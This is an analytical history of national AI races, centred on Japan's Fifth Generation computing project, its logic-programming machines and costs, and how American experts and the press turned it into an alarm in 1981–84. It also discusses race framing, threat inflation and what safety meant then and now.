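# National AI races: how fear of a rival country shapes research, public alarm and safety

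## What a national AI race is and how alarm can shape it

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) sponsored a conference in Tokyo to announce the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year national effort to build computers that draw conclusions from stored knowledge. *Introduction to the fifth generation*, a 1983 article in *Communications of the ACM*, lists it beside Japanese projects in supercomputing and robotics. The conference proceedings, Moto-oka (1981), *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, list an invited lecture by Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, the leading American advocate of expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to a narrow field). According to Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, Feigenbaum praised the project in Tokyo and called for more international collaboration. He then toured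 American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. Within three years the United States, Britain and the European Community had started their own large computing programmes.

Much of the present debate about the United States and China follows the same pattern. When one country announces an ambitious AI programme, who presents it as a threat? What does the resulting funding pay for? Does the race make the technology less safe?

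### Races, arms races and ordinary competition

A national AI race exists when governments or their advisers treat AI progress as a contest that one country wins at another's expense. Because this definition depends on the views of people with influence over policy, a race can exist even if the supposed rival is not competing. American advisers entered a race even if Garvey is right that the Japanese project included no plans for commercial products, let alone for dominating the world economy.

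An arms race is narrower than a national AI race because it involves states building up weapons in response to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear warheads. An AI programme may instead aim at translation, medicine or office work. The two overlap when a defence ministry funds AI, as with Strategic Computing, the billion-dollar programme that the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began in 1983. Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, calls the whole episode from 1981 onwards an arms race. This uses the term loosely, since MITI was a civilian ministry with industrial aims.

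Firms also compete, usually without any country winning or losing. In the early 1980s Cray Research and Control Data, both from Minnesota, competed to sell supercomputers, and the United States had little at stake in which of them got an order. But Fortune's *New Case For Protectionism* (1985) reported an argument from a group of "new trade theorists" that turns a contest between firms into one between states. High-tech industries, such as supercomputers, need heavy spending on research and have large economies of scale, so a few firms may come to dominate them and earn unusually high profits behind barriers that keep others out. A government could then use subsidies to win its own firms a bigger share of the world market, at the expense of foreign competitors. The conclusion holds only if the profits really are that high, and Fortune presented it as conditional.

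Scientific rivalry is different again, because scientists compete for credit and the loser can use the winner's result. Feigenbaum gives an example in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007). When Marvin Minsky of MIT published his idea of "frames", a way of organising knowledge inside a program, Feigenbaum and his colleagues Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked what was new about it, since their own list structures already did this. The dispute was among four Americans and didn't require any government ministry to take a side.

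Race framing means describing AI policy as a contest with a named rival country. An early example is Time's *The race is on to build fast, "intelligent" machines* (1983), which opens with Japanese researchers at work on the 21st floor of a Tokyo skyscraper. Alarm is publicly expressed fear that a rival country is about to take the technological lead, whether or not that fear is justified. Race framing can occur without alarm, as when a minister boasts that their country is winning.

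Neither term implies that the speaker is wrong. In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, the editors warn that the accuracy of the arms-race framing matters less than its power to fulfil itself by narrowing the choices politicians think they have. Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the collection, accepts that countries will compete over AI but objects to the framing. Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister, draws on Japan's experience to warn middle powers against complacency about new technology, which is a reason to want some alarm. These are experienced people's judgements rather than measurements, and the claim that the framing fulfils itself is causal and needs testing.

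### From announcement to safety practice

The worry about races assumes a causal chain with six stages. A government announces a programme, experts and officials abroad interpret it, the public becomes alarmed, legislators or ministries provide money, researchers change what they work on, and developers change how carefully they test and control their systems. Each stage may or may not cause the next, independently of the other links in the chain.

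| Step | Evidence that it held | Evidence that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement to interpretation | Letters, briefings and trip reports in which advisers draw conclusions from the foreign plan soon after its publication | Officials ignored the plan, or had reached the same conclusions before it |
| Interpretation to public alarm | Journalists and legislators repeat the experts' claims after the experts make them | Press coverage came first, or the fear never spread beyond specialists |
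| Alarm to funding | Budget requests that cite the rival, and sums above those in earlier plans | Planners had fixed the programme before the alarm, or old money received a new name |
| Funding to research priorities | Researchers move to subjects that the new programme favours | Laboratories carry on as before under new headings |
| Research priorities to safety practice | Developers shorten tests, lower standards or release systems against their own evidence, and give the rival as the reason | Testing stays the same or grows, or developers cut it for some other reason, such as cost |

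Timing usually makes it hard to tell whether alarm led to a programme. Garvey places two American programmes, Strategic Computing and the industrial consortium Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), within months of the 1983 book in which Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned of the danger from Japan. But thirteen companies, the number in MCC, seldom agree on a joint venture in a few months, so the date they began planning matters more than the launch date.

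Officials can also read news of a rival's progress and do nothing. A paper in the CIA's declassified files discusses what the Japanese were likely to achieve and whether Washington should help pay for the next supercomputer. Its writer saw "not now a strong commitment for US Government involvement" in any part of it. One official's assessment does not settle what the government thought, but documents like this can show when news about a rival did not lead to government action.

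Some steps in the chain can be skipped. A defence ministry can fund a response in secret, without public alarm, and a laboratory director who fears a foreign rival can cut testing without new funding. Alarm might even improve safety if some of the money goes to people who study how systems fail. Races could therefore reduce safety even if a middle step in the chain is weak, and a large budget does not prove that they do.

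### Four ideas about how alarm works

Social scientists have several explanations of how a foreign announcement leads to a domestic response. These explanations are easy to confuse, partly because they all concern what people say about the future or about foreigners.

The sociology of expectations is the study of how statements about the future attract money and commit people. An early example is Van Lente's (1993) thesis, *Promising technology*, whose central claim is that promises turn into requirements. A researcher promises a machine, a funder writes the promise into a plan, and then the researcher has to deliver and others have to keep up. One of his cases was the worldwide race for high-definition television. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, proposed that scholars study how people use talk of the future to gather resources and coordinate their work, instead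 of trying to predict the future themselves.

Garvey extends this from promises to threats. American AI researchers promised too much in the 1950s and 1960s, lost credibility and then lost funding. He argues that a threat could achieve what a promise no longer could, because both commit the speaker to a course of action. The comparison doesn't quite hold, because Feigenbaum warned of what Japan would do, and a warning about someone else doesn't commit the speaker to anything. That may be why such a warning is useful to a field with a record of broken promises.

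Techno-nationalism is the belief that a country's strength depends on owning advanced technology, so that a foreign advance counts as a loss at home. Robert Reich, later US labour secretary, is usually credited with coining the term in a 1987 essay. The American Prospect described the American version as the belief that foreigners exploit the country's openness, take market share in one industry after another and eventually rob it of control over its future. The magazine contrasted this with the view of most professional economists, that free movement across borders leaves everyone better off, and preferred a third position, an "outward-looking" economic nationalism. People outside the United States held such beliefs too. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, noted in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) in Reason that many people, including Japanese people, thought Japan's success had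 relied too heavily on imported science and technology.

The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver developed the concept of securitisation from the late 1980s, and then in a 1998 book with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde. On this view, calling something a security matter is itself an act. A speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, and an audience accepts this as grounds for measures "beyond rules that would otherwise bind", a phrase from the book quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that the three scholars counted environmental, economic, societal and political threats as well as military ones. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were attempting something of this kind with a civilian computing plan when they wrote that a large American project was "essential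 to the national defense".

Threat inflation means presenting a rival's capability or intent as greater than the available evidence supports. The term is older than its most useful definition, which Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, worked out for the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kaufmann wanted to separate inflation from ordinary caution, and gave four signs, any one of which is enough:

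- claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
- a consistent run of worst-case claims on questions that have little to do with each other
- double standards in weighing intelligence, in favour of the worst case
- circular reasoning, as when officials inferred Iraq's weapons from its hostility and its hostility from its weapons

Scholars disagree about why threat inflation succeeds. Kaufmann emphasized the White House's control of intelligence and its authority in foreign policy. A chapter from the Cato Institute points to interest groups, which gain a lot from an inflated threat while everyone else bears a small share of the cost. Only the second explanation applies easily to 1983, because Feigenbaum controlled no secret intelligence and the Japanese had published their plans in English, where anyone could check them.

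To see how much the four ideas differ, suppose that a country called Norland announces a ten-year, two-billion-dollar programme to build an AI system that designs computer chips without human engineers. The published plan schedules the first prototype for year eight. Norland's neighbour, Sudland, also makes chips.

A sociologist of expectations would study Sudland's researchers. They cite the Norland plan in their grant applications, the science ministry adds automatic chip design to its own programme, and two years later any laboratory without such a project has to explain why. This could happen even if Norland were a close ally, or if a company in Sudland had made the announcement.

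Sudland's industry minister expresses techno-nationalism by saying that cheaper chips from Norland would be a defeat, because Norlanders would own the machine that designed them, and by asking for subsidies for Sudland's firms. The minister has not said that Sudland's survival is at stake, and is willing to wait until the next budget for the subsidies.

A prime minister might tell parliament that the nation will not survive as an independent state without its own AI system, and ask to spend outside the budget rules. This is an attempt at securitisation, which succeeds only if parliament agrees.

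Threat inflation is the only one of the four ideas that needs evidence about the rival, in this case Norland. An adviser testifies that the machine will be running in three years, but the plan gives eight and independent engineers think even eight is optimistic, so the testimony is inflation by Kaufmann's first test. If the plan had said three years and the engineers had agreed, nobody would have inflated anything. The prime minister's speech would still be securitisation, the industry minister would still be a techno-nationalist and the laboratories would still be chasing grants, because the other three ideas are compatible with a real threat. The evidence for threat inflation has to be what was available at the time. The Japanese project later disappointed its admirers, but that does not show that fear of it was unreasonable in 1983.

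### Two meanings of safety

Safety meant something different to people who worried about military computing in the 1980s than it does to AI developers now. For a 1980s military system, it meant that an automated vehicle, cockpit aid or command system did what its operators intended in battle, that people kept control over the use of force, and that a program error or false warning did not start or widen a war. People knew the system's purpose in advance, and roughly where it could fail.

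Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and their developers cannot list all their uses in advance. Safety here means that a model does not give serious help to people planning mass harm, for instance with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and stays within the limits its developers and users have set. It also means that the developers can detect and correct failures of either kind. A failure can happen during training or testing, before the model's release.

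We have no common scale for judging whether one period was safer than the other, but we can more easily compare how developers behaved. For both periods, we can ask how much they tested, what standard they required, whether they ever delayed a system because of test results, and whether fear of a rival changed any of this. The safety of a system is also different from national security. A government may be right that a hurried system makes the country more secure, even if another year of work would have made the system itself safer.

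### What each kind of evidence can establish

Archives and testimony can show who said what, in what order, and sometimes why. Documents from the time are better for this than memories. Brown and Michael found that people tend to revise their former expectations to match what happened, and Garvey reports an example: after Japan's economy slumped in the early 1990s, many American computer scientists claimed that they had never taken the Fifth Generation project seriously. Historians can also claim more than their evidence supports. Garvey describes the Feigenbaum of 1981 as "starved of funding", which supplies a motive for the alarm, but in the oral history that Garvey cites, Feigenbaum says that DARPA had funded his group very strongly all along. Feigenbaum may be making the past look better than it was. The budget files could settle the question, but until they do, the motive is a conjecture.

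Budgets show what governments requested and spent, but not what they would have spent without the alarm. Comparing several alarms helps with that, but there are few cases and they differ in many ways. Kaufmann, who studied only one, declined to predict the future from it. Texts and surveys show who used race language and whether the public shared the fear. They don't show whether the language affected spending. A mathematical model shows what follows if competitors behave as its author assumes. Experiments can isolate a cause, but they use volunteers or simulated players instead of ministers and laboratory directors. Records of actual safety practice are the most direct evidence about danger, but they seldom reveal the reason for a decision, because a developer who fears a foreign rival usually has domestic competitors as well.

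## Japan's Fifth Generation project: what was planned and what was built

The Fifth Generation project grew out of a long committee study. In the mid-1970s MITI asked the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit backed by government and industry, to investigate a computer that would depart from existing designs. Committees of university, company and government researchers took up the work in 1979. Koichi Furukawa, one of those researchers, counted well over a hundred meetings in an overview reprinted in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). The committees also considered supercomputers and better workstations, but by the end of 1980 they had decided on machines that draw inferences from stored knowledge.

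MITI's separate supercomputer project began in January 1982. Its target was ten billion arithmetic operations a second, which would have put the machine in direct competition with American Cray computers. In *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, the computer scientist Brian Gaines complained that much of the press coverage had confused this project with the Fifth Generation. The confusion mattered because the supercomputer threatened an existing American business, while the nearest thing to a Fifth Generation computer on sale was a specialised AI workstation with a small market.

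### What MITI wanted

The planners gave their reasons in English in JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1981). They wrote that Japan had become an economic power, no longer needed to "chase" more developed countries, and should do original research and lead. Furukawa, writing from inside the project, describes the same change. Earlier national computer projects had helped Japanese industry catch up, while this one would take risks on new technology and share the results with the world. Pride was also a motive. The Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro (1992) looked back at a report he had written ten years earlier, which said the project would refute the charge that Japan exploited imported knowledge and gave nothing back.

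The Japanese language was a more practical problem, because its thousands of characters were hard to enter and process on computers built for the Latin alphabet. MITI had already spent about 22 billion yen between 1971 and 1980 on machine recognition of characters and images. *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) reports that Toshiba and Fujitsu turned some of this work into products, including machines that read addresses for the post office, and that some of the image-processing technology passed to the Fifth Generation project. The 1981 plan went much further, calling for computers that would accept speech, pictures and everyday language, so that people without training could use them, and for machines that would translate between several languages.

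The planners also expected an "information society" in which computers would ease Japan's social problems. Farming, fishing, distribution and public services had gained little from automation. The country had few natural resources, and its population was ageing unusually fast. JIPDEC hoped to make information "a new resource comparable to food and energy". Gaines suggested a different economic reason for the project. Chip factories would soon make more than professional users could buy, only consumers could buy the surplus, and they would buy computers only if they were easy to use. This is an outsider's reconstruction, but it explains why speech and ordinary language ranked so high on the list.

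The plan had commercial aims. JIPDEC expected Fifth Generation computers to be in wide use in the 1990s, to help Japan meet international competition, and to give the country "a means of bargaining power". A foreign reader could reasonably have found this worrying, but might have been reassured by MITI's record in software, which was much worse than its record in chips. In 1966 the ministry had brought Hitachi, Fujitsu and NEC into a joint company to write a common programming language, with 200 engineers and a subsidy of 2 billion yen. The effort failed completely, as Cusumano recounts, and MITI dissolved the company in 1972. Later attempts at shared software packages and an automated "software factory" also produced little that customers wanted.

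### Logic as a programming language

The project's central technical bet was logic programming. In most programming languages, the programmer writes a list of steps for the computer to carry out. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by looking for a proof. The best-known language of this kind is Prolog, and ICOT, the institute that ran the project, started with it. Here is a small Prolog program about a family:

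```
parent(hana, kenji).
parent(kenji, yumi).

ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y).
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), ancestor(Z, Y).
```

The first two lines are facts: Hana is a parent of Kenji, and Kenji is a parent of Yumi. The last two are rules, in which `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters stand for anyone. So X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of some Z who is an ancestor of Y.

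Suppose a user asks whether Hana is an ancestor of Yumi. Prolog proceeds like this:

1. It tries the first rule, which requires Hana to be Yumi's parent. No fact matches, so it goes back.
2. It tries the second rule, which requires Hana to be the parent of some Z. The first fact matches, with Kenji as Z.
3. It now has to prove that Kenji is an ancestor of Yumi. The first rule requires Kenji to be Yumi's parent, and the second fact supplies this. The answer is yes.

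The programmer gave the computer no instructions for searching a family tree, and the computer can use the same rules to answer other questions, such as who all of Yumi's ancestors are. This approach was attractive for the knowledge-based systems that MITI wanted, because a lawyer's or engineer's knowledge could in principle be entered as facts and rules, and one general procedure would do the reasoning.

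Each time the computer applies a rule or matches a fact, it performs roughly one logical inference. The project measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS). The question about Hana takes about five inferences, counting the false start, but a realistic program with thousands of rules can take millions. Gaines reports that ICOT wanted its first machine, due in December 1983, to reach 30,000 LIPS. The final prototype was meant to have about a thousand processors and reach between 100 million and one billion LIPS.

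### Why the machines had to work in parallel

A single processor seemed unable to deliver a gain of that size, but logic programs appeared to offer natural ways to divide the work. One processor could try the first ancestor rule while another tried the second, or two processors could work on the two conditions inside one rule. In the longer ancestor rule, however, both conditions mention Z, so a processor trying to prove that Z is an ancestor of Yumi can do little useful work until the other has found out who Z is.

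Prolog had no good way to express this kind of waiting and communication. Furukawa called its lack of concurrency (the ability to describe several activities going on at once) a "serious problem inherent to Prolog". ICOT's researchers looked at newer languages by Keith Clark and Steve Gregory in Britain and by Shapiro in Israel. Kazunori Ueda, an ICOT researcher, then designed a simpler language called Guarded Horn Clauses, which became the core of the project's main language, KL1.

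In these languages each rule begins with a guard, a test that must succeed before the program can use the rule. When one rule passes its test, the program commits to it and abandons the alternatives. Processors then don't have to keep track of choices they may later need to undo, which makes it much easier to coordinate hundreds of them. But the program loses Prolog's automatic search, which was part of the appeal of logic programming. Prolog can find one of Yumi's ancestors, then go back and find the next, whereas a KL1 programmer who wants every answer has to write that search explicitly.

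### The institute and its machines

In 1982 MITI and the computer manufacturers founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo. Its research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, came from MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory. Most of the researchers were young company engineers on loan for a few years. According to Uchida's *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (1994), ICOT started with about 40 researchers and had 90 by 1991, when another 500 people worked on the project at companies under contract.

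The plan divided ten years into three stages, and MITI later added an eleventh year to evaluate and improve the prototype.

| Fiscal years | Purpose | Main machines | MITI budget, billion yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–84 | Basic tools | PSI, a workstation with one processor | about 8 |
| 1985–88 | Small and medium subsystems | Multi-PSI, an experimental parallel machine | about 22 |
| 1989–91 | Complete prototype | Parallel inference machines (PIM) | about 21 |
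| 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | PIM | 3.6 |

ICOT's partners built five models of the parallel inference machine. PIM/p had 512 processors and a peak speed of 156 million logical inferences per second, and PIM/m reached 153 million with 256 processors. In its *Fifth Generation Computer Project Final Evaluation Report*, the government-appointed Committee for Promoting the Development of Basic Computer Technology (1993) wrote that this was the fastest inference in the world, about a hundred times faster than a general-purpose mainframe, and that the machines had far exceeded the original target of 100 million. The original target was a range from 100 million to a billion, so the machines exceeded only the bottom of it. The committee's figure of more than 1,000 processors is a total for all five models, and no single machine had 1,000.

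The software results are more impressive than the peak speeds, because parallel computers often waste much of their power when a problem doesn't divide neatly. ICOT's theorem prover, MGTP, ran more than 200 times faster on 256 processors than on one. It settled some open problems about quasigroups, algebraic structures whose multiplication tables contain each element once in every row and column. A program that simulated electronic circuits ran 166 times faster on 256 processors and took only about three person-months to write. The committee estimated that conventional methods would have taken at least ten times as long. Another program, HELIC-II, combined statutes with past cases to suggest how the law might apply to a new case.

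ICOT never built the interfaces for speech and image input. The committee explains that researchers discovered how much background knowledge a computer would need before it could make sense of speech or pictures. From the middle of the project they concentrated on written language and knowledge representation, dropping the most visible promise of 1981, a computer that anyone could talk to.

Ordinary computers were also catching up fast. After 1992 ICOT rewrote KL1 to run on commercial machines, and Uchida reports that software ICOT released in November 1993 ran at 3.7 million LIPS on a DEC Alpha computer. PIM/p's peak speed works out to about 300,000 LIPS for each of its 512 processors, so one commercial processor was about as fast as twelve of ICOT's. The comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different test programs, but it suggests that a customer who wanted fast inference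 had little reason to buy a special machine.

### What the project cost

English-language accounts of the project put its cost at anywhere from 450 million dollars to more than 500 million. The yen figures are much closer together. Kahaner's totals for each stage add up to 54.6 billion yen, the official evaluation gives about 54 billion, and Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives 54.15 billion. A two-year follow-on project added 2.6 billion, bringing the total to just under 57 billion.

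Furukawa says that MITI covered the whole budget, so these sums are government money. The companies had invested in ICOT and lent it their engineers, and any money they spent on their own related work is presumably additional.

Estimates of the project's cost in dollars differ mostly because they use different exchange rates. Ishikawa converted at 130 yen to the dollar and got 417 million dollars. The same amount of yen is worth 225 million dollars at about 240 yen, a typical rate in the project's first years, and 500 million at 108 yen, a rate reached in 1993. Converting each stage at the average rates for its own years gives a total of roughly 340 million dollars for the eleven-year project.

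Figures from the early 1980s are also a problem because they can only be forecasts. MITI negotiated the budget with the Ministry of Finance one year at a time, so nobody in 1982 could know the ten-year total. A 1983 forecast of 450 million dollars meant about 108 billion yen at the exchange rate of the time, twice what MITI actually spent. It looks accurate today only because the yen later rose so much against the dollar. The actual sum was still large by MITI's standards for software research. Sigma, a late-1980s project to standardise programming tools, had about 25 billion yen from government and companies combined.

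### Failure or basic research?

When the project ended in 1992, Tech Monitor reported that MITI had admitted missing its goal of computers that solve problems by inference as people do, and that most participants had built one-off prototypes and put none into production. In *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), Feigenbaum, who had done so much to spread the alarm, and his fellow AI researcher Howard Shrobe gave a more mixed verdict. They praised KL1 as an excellent system and accepted that the machines' speed was in the planned range, but the applications had remained demonstrations. They blamed the manufacturers' disenchantment on the lack of programs that customers found useful and the reliance on a language outside the mainstream.

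ICOT's own people conceded much of this. Uchida, who wrote the institute's report on the follow-on project, says that a high-level MITI committee thought well of the research academically but doubted that companies could sell it within a few years. All the major software ran only on the parallel inference machines, which almost nobody outside the project had, and the follow-on project was set up largely to fix that.

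Defenders of the project usually say that critics are judging it by a goal it never had. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) argues that MITI never meant to raise industrial competitiveness, and that the project achieved its purpose of doing basic research for the international community. "Never" is too strong, given what JIPDEC published in 1981. The defence works better for ICOT than for MITI, because ICOT largely built the prototype and underlying technology it had undertaken to build, apart from the missing interfaces. But the planners had also told the public to expect Fifth Generation computers in wide use during the 1990s, which didn't happen.

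Donahue gives another reason for the poor reputation in *The Next Generation Computer*: American visitors did not find the concerns of American AI research reflected at ICOT and, not seeing that the Japanese had different objectives, described the project as a puzzling failure. This may well explain some of the harsher American judgements, but it can't explain away the shortfall in speech input, which was a Japanese objective from the start.

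Judged as basic research, the project received favourable assessments, but they were not very independent. In June 1992 ICOT invited foreign specialists to assess its work. The German logician Wolfgang Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for both machines and software. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, called the project a major success, above all for its influence on software research in Japan and on how governments organise joint research. Shapiro, who was there, described one member after another of a "Logic Programming Mafia" standing up to praise the project and urge the two MITI officials present to extend ICOT's life. His candour is more persuasive because he had a stake in the field himself, as his own programming language had influenced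 KL1.

Some evaluators thought that MITI had organised the research badly. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* says that fixed phases, milestones and hardware were better suited to industrial development than to ten years of basic research. ICOT's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project* says that the planners settled the details of each stage only after the previous one had ended. These accounts can both be right, because ICOT changed its language and dropped its speech work along the way but kept its commitment to logic and special parallel hardware to the end, even as commercial processors improved.

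The project's clearest lasting gains were in people and software. About 30 researchers moved from the project to major universities between 1991 and 1993. By the end of 1994, more than 2,100 people had downloaded ICOT's free software, and dozens of universities were teaching with the new version of KL1. The work reached other researchers, but these figures are not enough to judge whether the same engineers and 54 billion yen would have achieved more on another subject.

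Treleaven defended the choice of logic by arguing that planners in 1981 had no real alternative, because neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, were "a good seven years away". He also wrote that replacing every mention of logic in the Fifth Generation plan with neural networks would make it almost identical to the plans for MITI's next big computing project.

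## How the Japanese announcement became an American alarm, 1981 to 1984

Americans who read about the Fifth Generation project in 1983 had the published plan and some reports from visitors, and their own experience of Japanese competition made the plan easy to believe. Nobody could know yet that ICOT would drop speech input or that ordinary processors would catch up with its machines.

### Why Americans were ready to worry

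John McCarthy reviewed Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book, *The Fifth Generation*, in the April 1984 issue of Reason and attributed the fuss over the Japanese announcement partly to its timing. Japan had overtaken the Soviet Union as the world's second industrial power and had become the leading carmaker. The United States had just been through a recession, and its industrial productivity had stagnated. Journalists were tired of the energy crisis, McCarthy wrote, and the West was ready for "another bout of viewing with alarm". He also described a publicity cycle for AI of about seven years, in which every editor wants a story for a while and then they all suddenly lose interest. The Japanese announcement came as interest was rising.

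Some of the worry in the American computer industry was about Japanese manufacturing and had little to do with AI. In *The Engineering of the VAX-11 Computing Environment*, Gordon Bell, vice president for engineering at the computer maker DEC, claimed that the Japanese had turned the world's industries into distributors of their products, and named semiconductors and computers as the next concern. Bell also used "fifth generation" to mean computers of every size communicating over Ethernet, a standard for local networks, rather than ICOT's logic programming machines.

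AI researchers had a different reason to be anxious. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec, quoted by Garvey, recalled that his colleagues had promised DARPA too much, felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, and so promised more. In the 1970s the agency cut some contracts from two million dollars a year to almost nothing, which Feigenbaum called the "end of Eden".

Some laboratories escaped the cuts. In his Computer History Museum interviews, Feigenbaum says that his DARPA contract helped pay for *The Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field that he and his students began in 1976. He says the agency asked only whether the science was good, not how each dollar served defence. If this is right, his laboratory was comfortably funded in the late 1970s, although he had seen others lose their funding and knew he could lose his.

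### From Tokyo to Washington

Feigenbaum had Japanese contacts and saw the Fifth Generation plan early. His American lecture tour became so heavy that his doctor told him to stop travelling. *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (Warren, 1982) gave AI Magazine's readers a personal view of the project, its significance and the reactions to it. David Warren, then at the research institute SRI, was a leading authority on Prolog, the language ICOT started with. People were therefore already reacting to the project in 1982, before Feigenbaum and McCorduck had published anything about it for the general public.

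The book grew out of the lectures. Feigenbaum persuaded Pamela McCorduck, an old friend who had written a history of AI, to listen to them, question him and write the book. He says in the Computer History Museum interviews that they talked for dozens of hours, perhaps hundreds. He also says he wanted to reach the senators, representatives and officials who would have to fund AI, along with industry and "a New York audience". He noticed that these people were already interested in the rise of Japan.

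The press took up the book quickly. In July 1983 COMPUTE! (1983), a magazine for owners of home computers, described it as a call to arms for a country that wanted to survive as a technological nation, and not a "scare" book meant to justify trade barriers. The magazine called the Japanese effort a crash programme to build a new type of "super computer", which made it easy to confuse with MITI's separate supercomputer project.

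Newsweek ran a cover story on 4 July. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the magazine predicted robot weapons and battlefield advisers, and quoted the head of DARPA's computing office, who called this "a very sexy area to the military". His agency was about to seek money for Strategic Computing. Newsweek's readers were hearing from a prospective funder as well as from worried academics, so the story was not simply journalists repeating Feigenbaum.

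Feigenbaum estimated that the book sold about 500,000 copies. That figure includes translations, among them an unauthorised Chinese one, so it does not measure how many Americans read the book.

There is less evidence about Congress. Feigenbaum remembers a visit from Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico and his staff, who asked whether the Japanese were a real problem and whether the United States was falling behind. The visit shows that a legislator took the question seriously and hadn't yet made up his mind. Feigenbaum also says that the book got congressional staffs behind Strategic Computing, but he is judging his own book's influence. Hearing transcripts and staff memos from 1983 and 1984 would be better evidence, because they would show whose warnings the legislators cited and whether they had planned to spend the money anyway.

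American readers could also hear from the Japanese side. In August 1984, Creative Computing printed *The fifth generation* by Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984), which begins with the lesson from Sun Tzu's *Art of War* that knowledge is power and adds that officers of the Imperial Japanese Navy memorised the treatise in the Second World War. Ten pages later, Creative Computing (1984) interviewed ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, who said that building the new computers would take cooperation between Japan, America and other countries. Fuchi had a project to defend and would naturally say this, but readers could weigh his statement against the article's military references.

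### The argument of *The Fifth Generation*

Garvey sets out the case that Feigenbaum and McCorduck make in their opening pages. With the conclusion they draw later in the book, it runs as follows:

1. Computers are creating a new wealth of nations, in which knowledge matters more than material resources.
2. Japan has few natural resources, so it has no choice but to dominate the existing computer industry and build a "knowledge industry". This would make it the world's dominant industrial power.
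3. The United States must therefore start a large, concentrated project of its own, or become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society".

McCarthy agreed that knowledge engineering, the craft of building expert systems, would become more important. Companies had begun to pay for its results. He doubted the authors' prediction that it would dominate computing by the 1990s, because many of its goals needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule.

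Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who had written the early conversation program ELIZA, made a more basic objection in The New York Review of Books. Feigenbaum and McCorduck claimed that computers produce information. Weizenbaum replied that computers only transform it, and usually lose some. His example was a machine that adds 2 and 5 to get 7. The original numbers can't be recovered from the 7. He compared this to a power station, which transforms energy and doesn't create it. His point is correct, but it does little to weaken a claim about wealth, since electricity companies profit from transforming energy.

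A story Feigenbaum told much later is more damaging. His Stanford colleagues had built MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing blood infections, and then removed the medical knowledge to leave a general reasoning program called EMYCIN. Stanford mailed out hundreds of copies. Teknowledge, a company Feigenbaum had helped found, spent a million dollars writing its own version, but by the time it came out, another firm was selling something similar for 99 dollars. Such software could be very useful and still earn its makers very little. If so, a country that led in knowledge engineering might have trouble keeping the profits at home, and the danger from Japan depended on Japan being able to keep them.

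**Japan's need to dominate.** Japan did not need to dominate computing to pay for the oil and iron it lacked. It only had to export something, and it was already doing that very well with cars. The motive attributed to Japan was not invented, however, since JIPDEC's own report had given much the same one.

McCarthy had first-hand evidence about whether it could do so. He studied common sense, the everyday knowledge a person uses to see that a plan won't work because the shop is closed on Sundays. The Fifth Generation plan required machines with this kind of knowledge. When McCarthy visited ICOT and asked who was working on it, he was told "no-one". He thought the parallel logic machines would very probably succeed, because building them was straightforward engineering. He was much less hopeful about common sense, which he thought an unsuitable subject for engineers on three-year loan from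 computer companies.

McCarthy also told Reason's readers that ICOT was still a tiny part of Japan's computer effort. In an earlier draft for Reason, he had noted that the institute held open conferences in English, published a journal in English and welcomed foreign scientists. Secrecy was therefore unlikely to give it an advantage. In the same draft he called the rest of Japan's computer research very competitive. He took Japanese competition seriously but thought it came mostly from outside ICOT.

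Other contemporaries also expected less than Feigenbaum and McCorduck did. Weizenbaum predicted "remarkable hardware", but nothing radically ahead of American designs. Bolter (1984), writing in Daedalus, thought that, apart from robots and narrow expert systems, AI was years and perhaps decades from fulfilling its economic and military promise. A 1992 New York Times story, reprinted by San José State University, quotes Fuchi as saying that critics in Japan had called the project too reckless ten years earlier.

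Kaufmann's first test for threat inflation relies on disinterested experts, and none of these experts was wholly disinterested. But McCarthy's doubts are more credible because he ran AI research himself and stood to gain if a frightened government paid for more of it. By this test, the forecast that Japan would build fast inference machines was reasonable, and it turned out roughly right. The forecast that the project would help make Japan the world's dominant industrial power was inflated, and readers could have seen that in 1983.

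**The need for an American project.** McCarthy concentrated on whether the government should run one big project. Even if knowledge was the new wealth and Japan was about to capture it, another kind of spending might work better. He argued that the Apollo programme could cut everything outside its plan because the plan was precise from the start and needed no new scientific discoveries. AI had no such plan, and the same ruthlessness would be disastrous when nobody could predict which research would matter. A single official programme might also adopt the ideas of whichever group had the best political skills. He noted that the integrated circuits of the day came from an approach that had failed to win government support in 1960.

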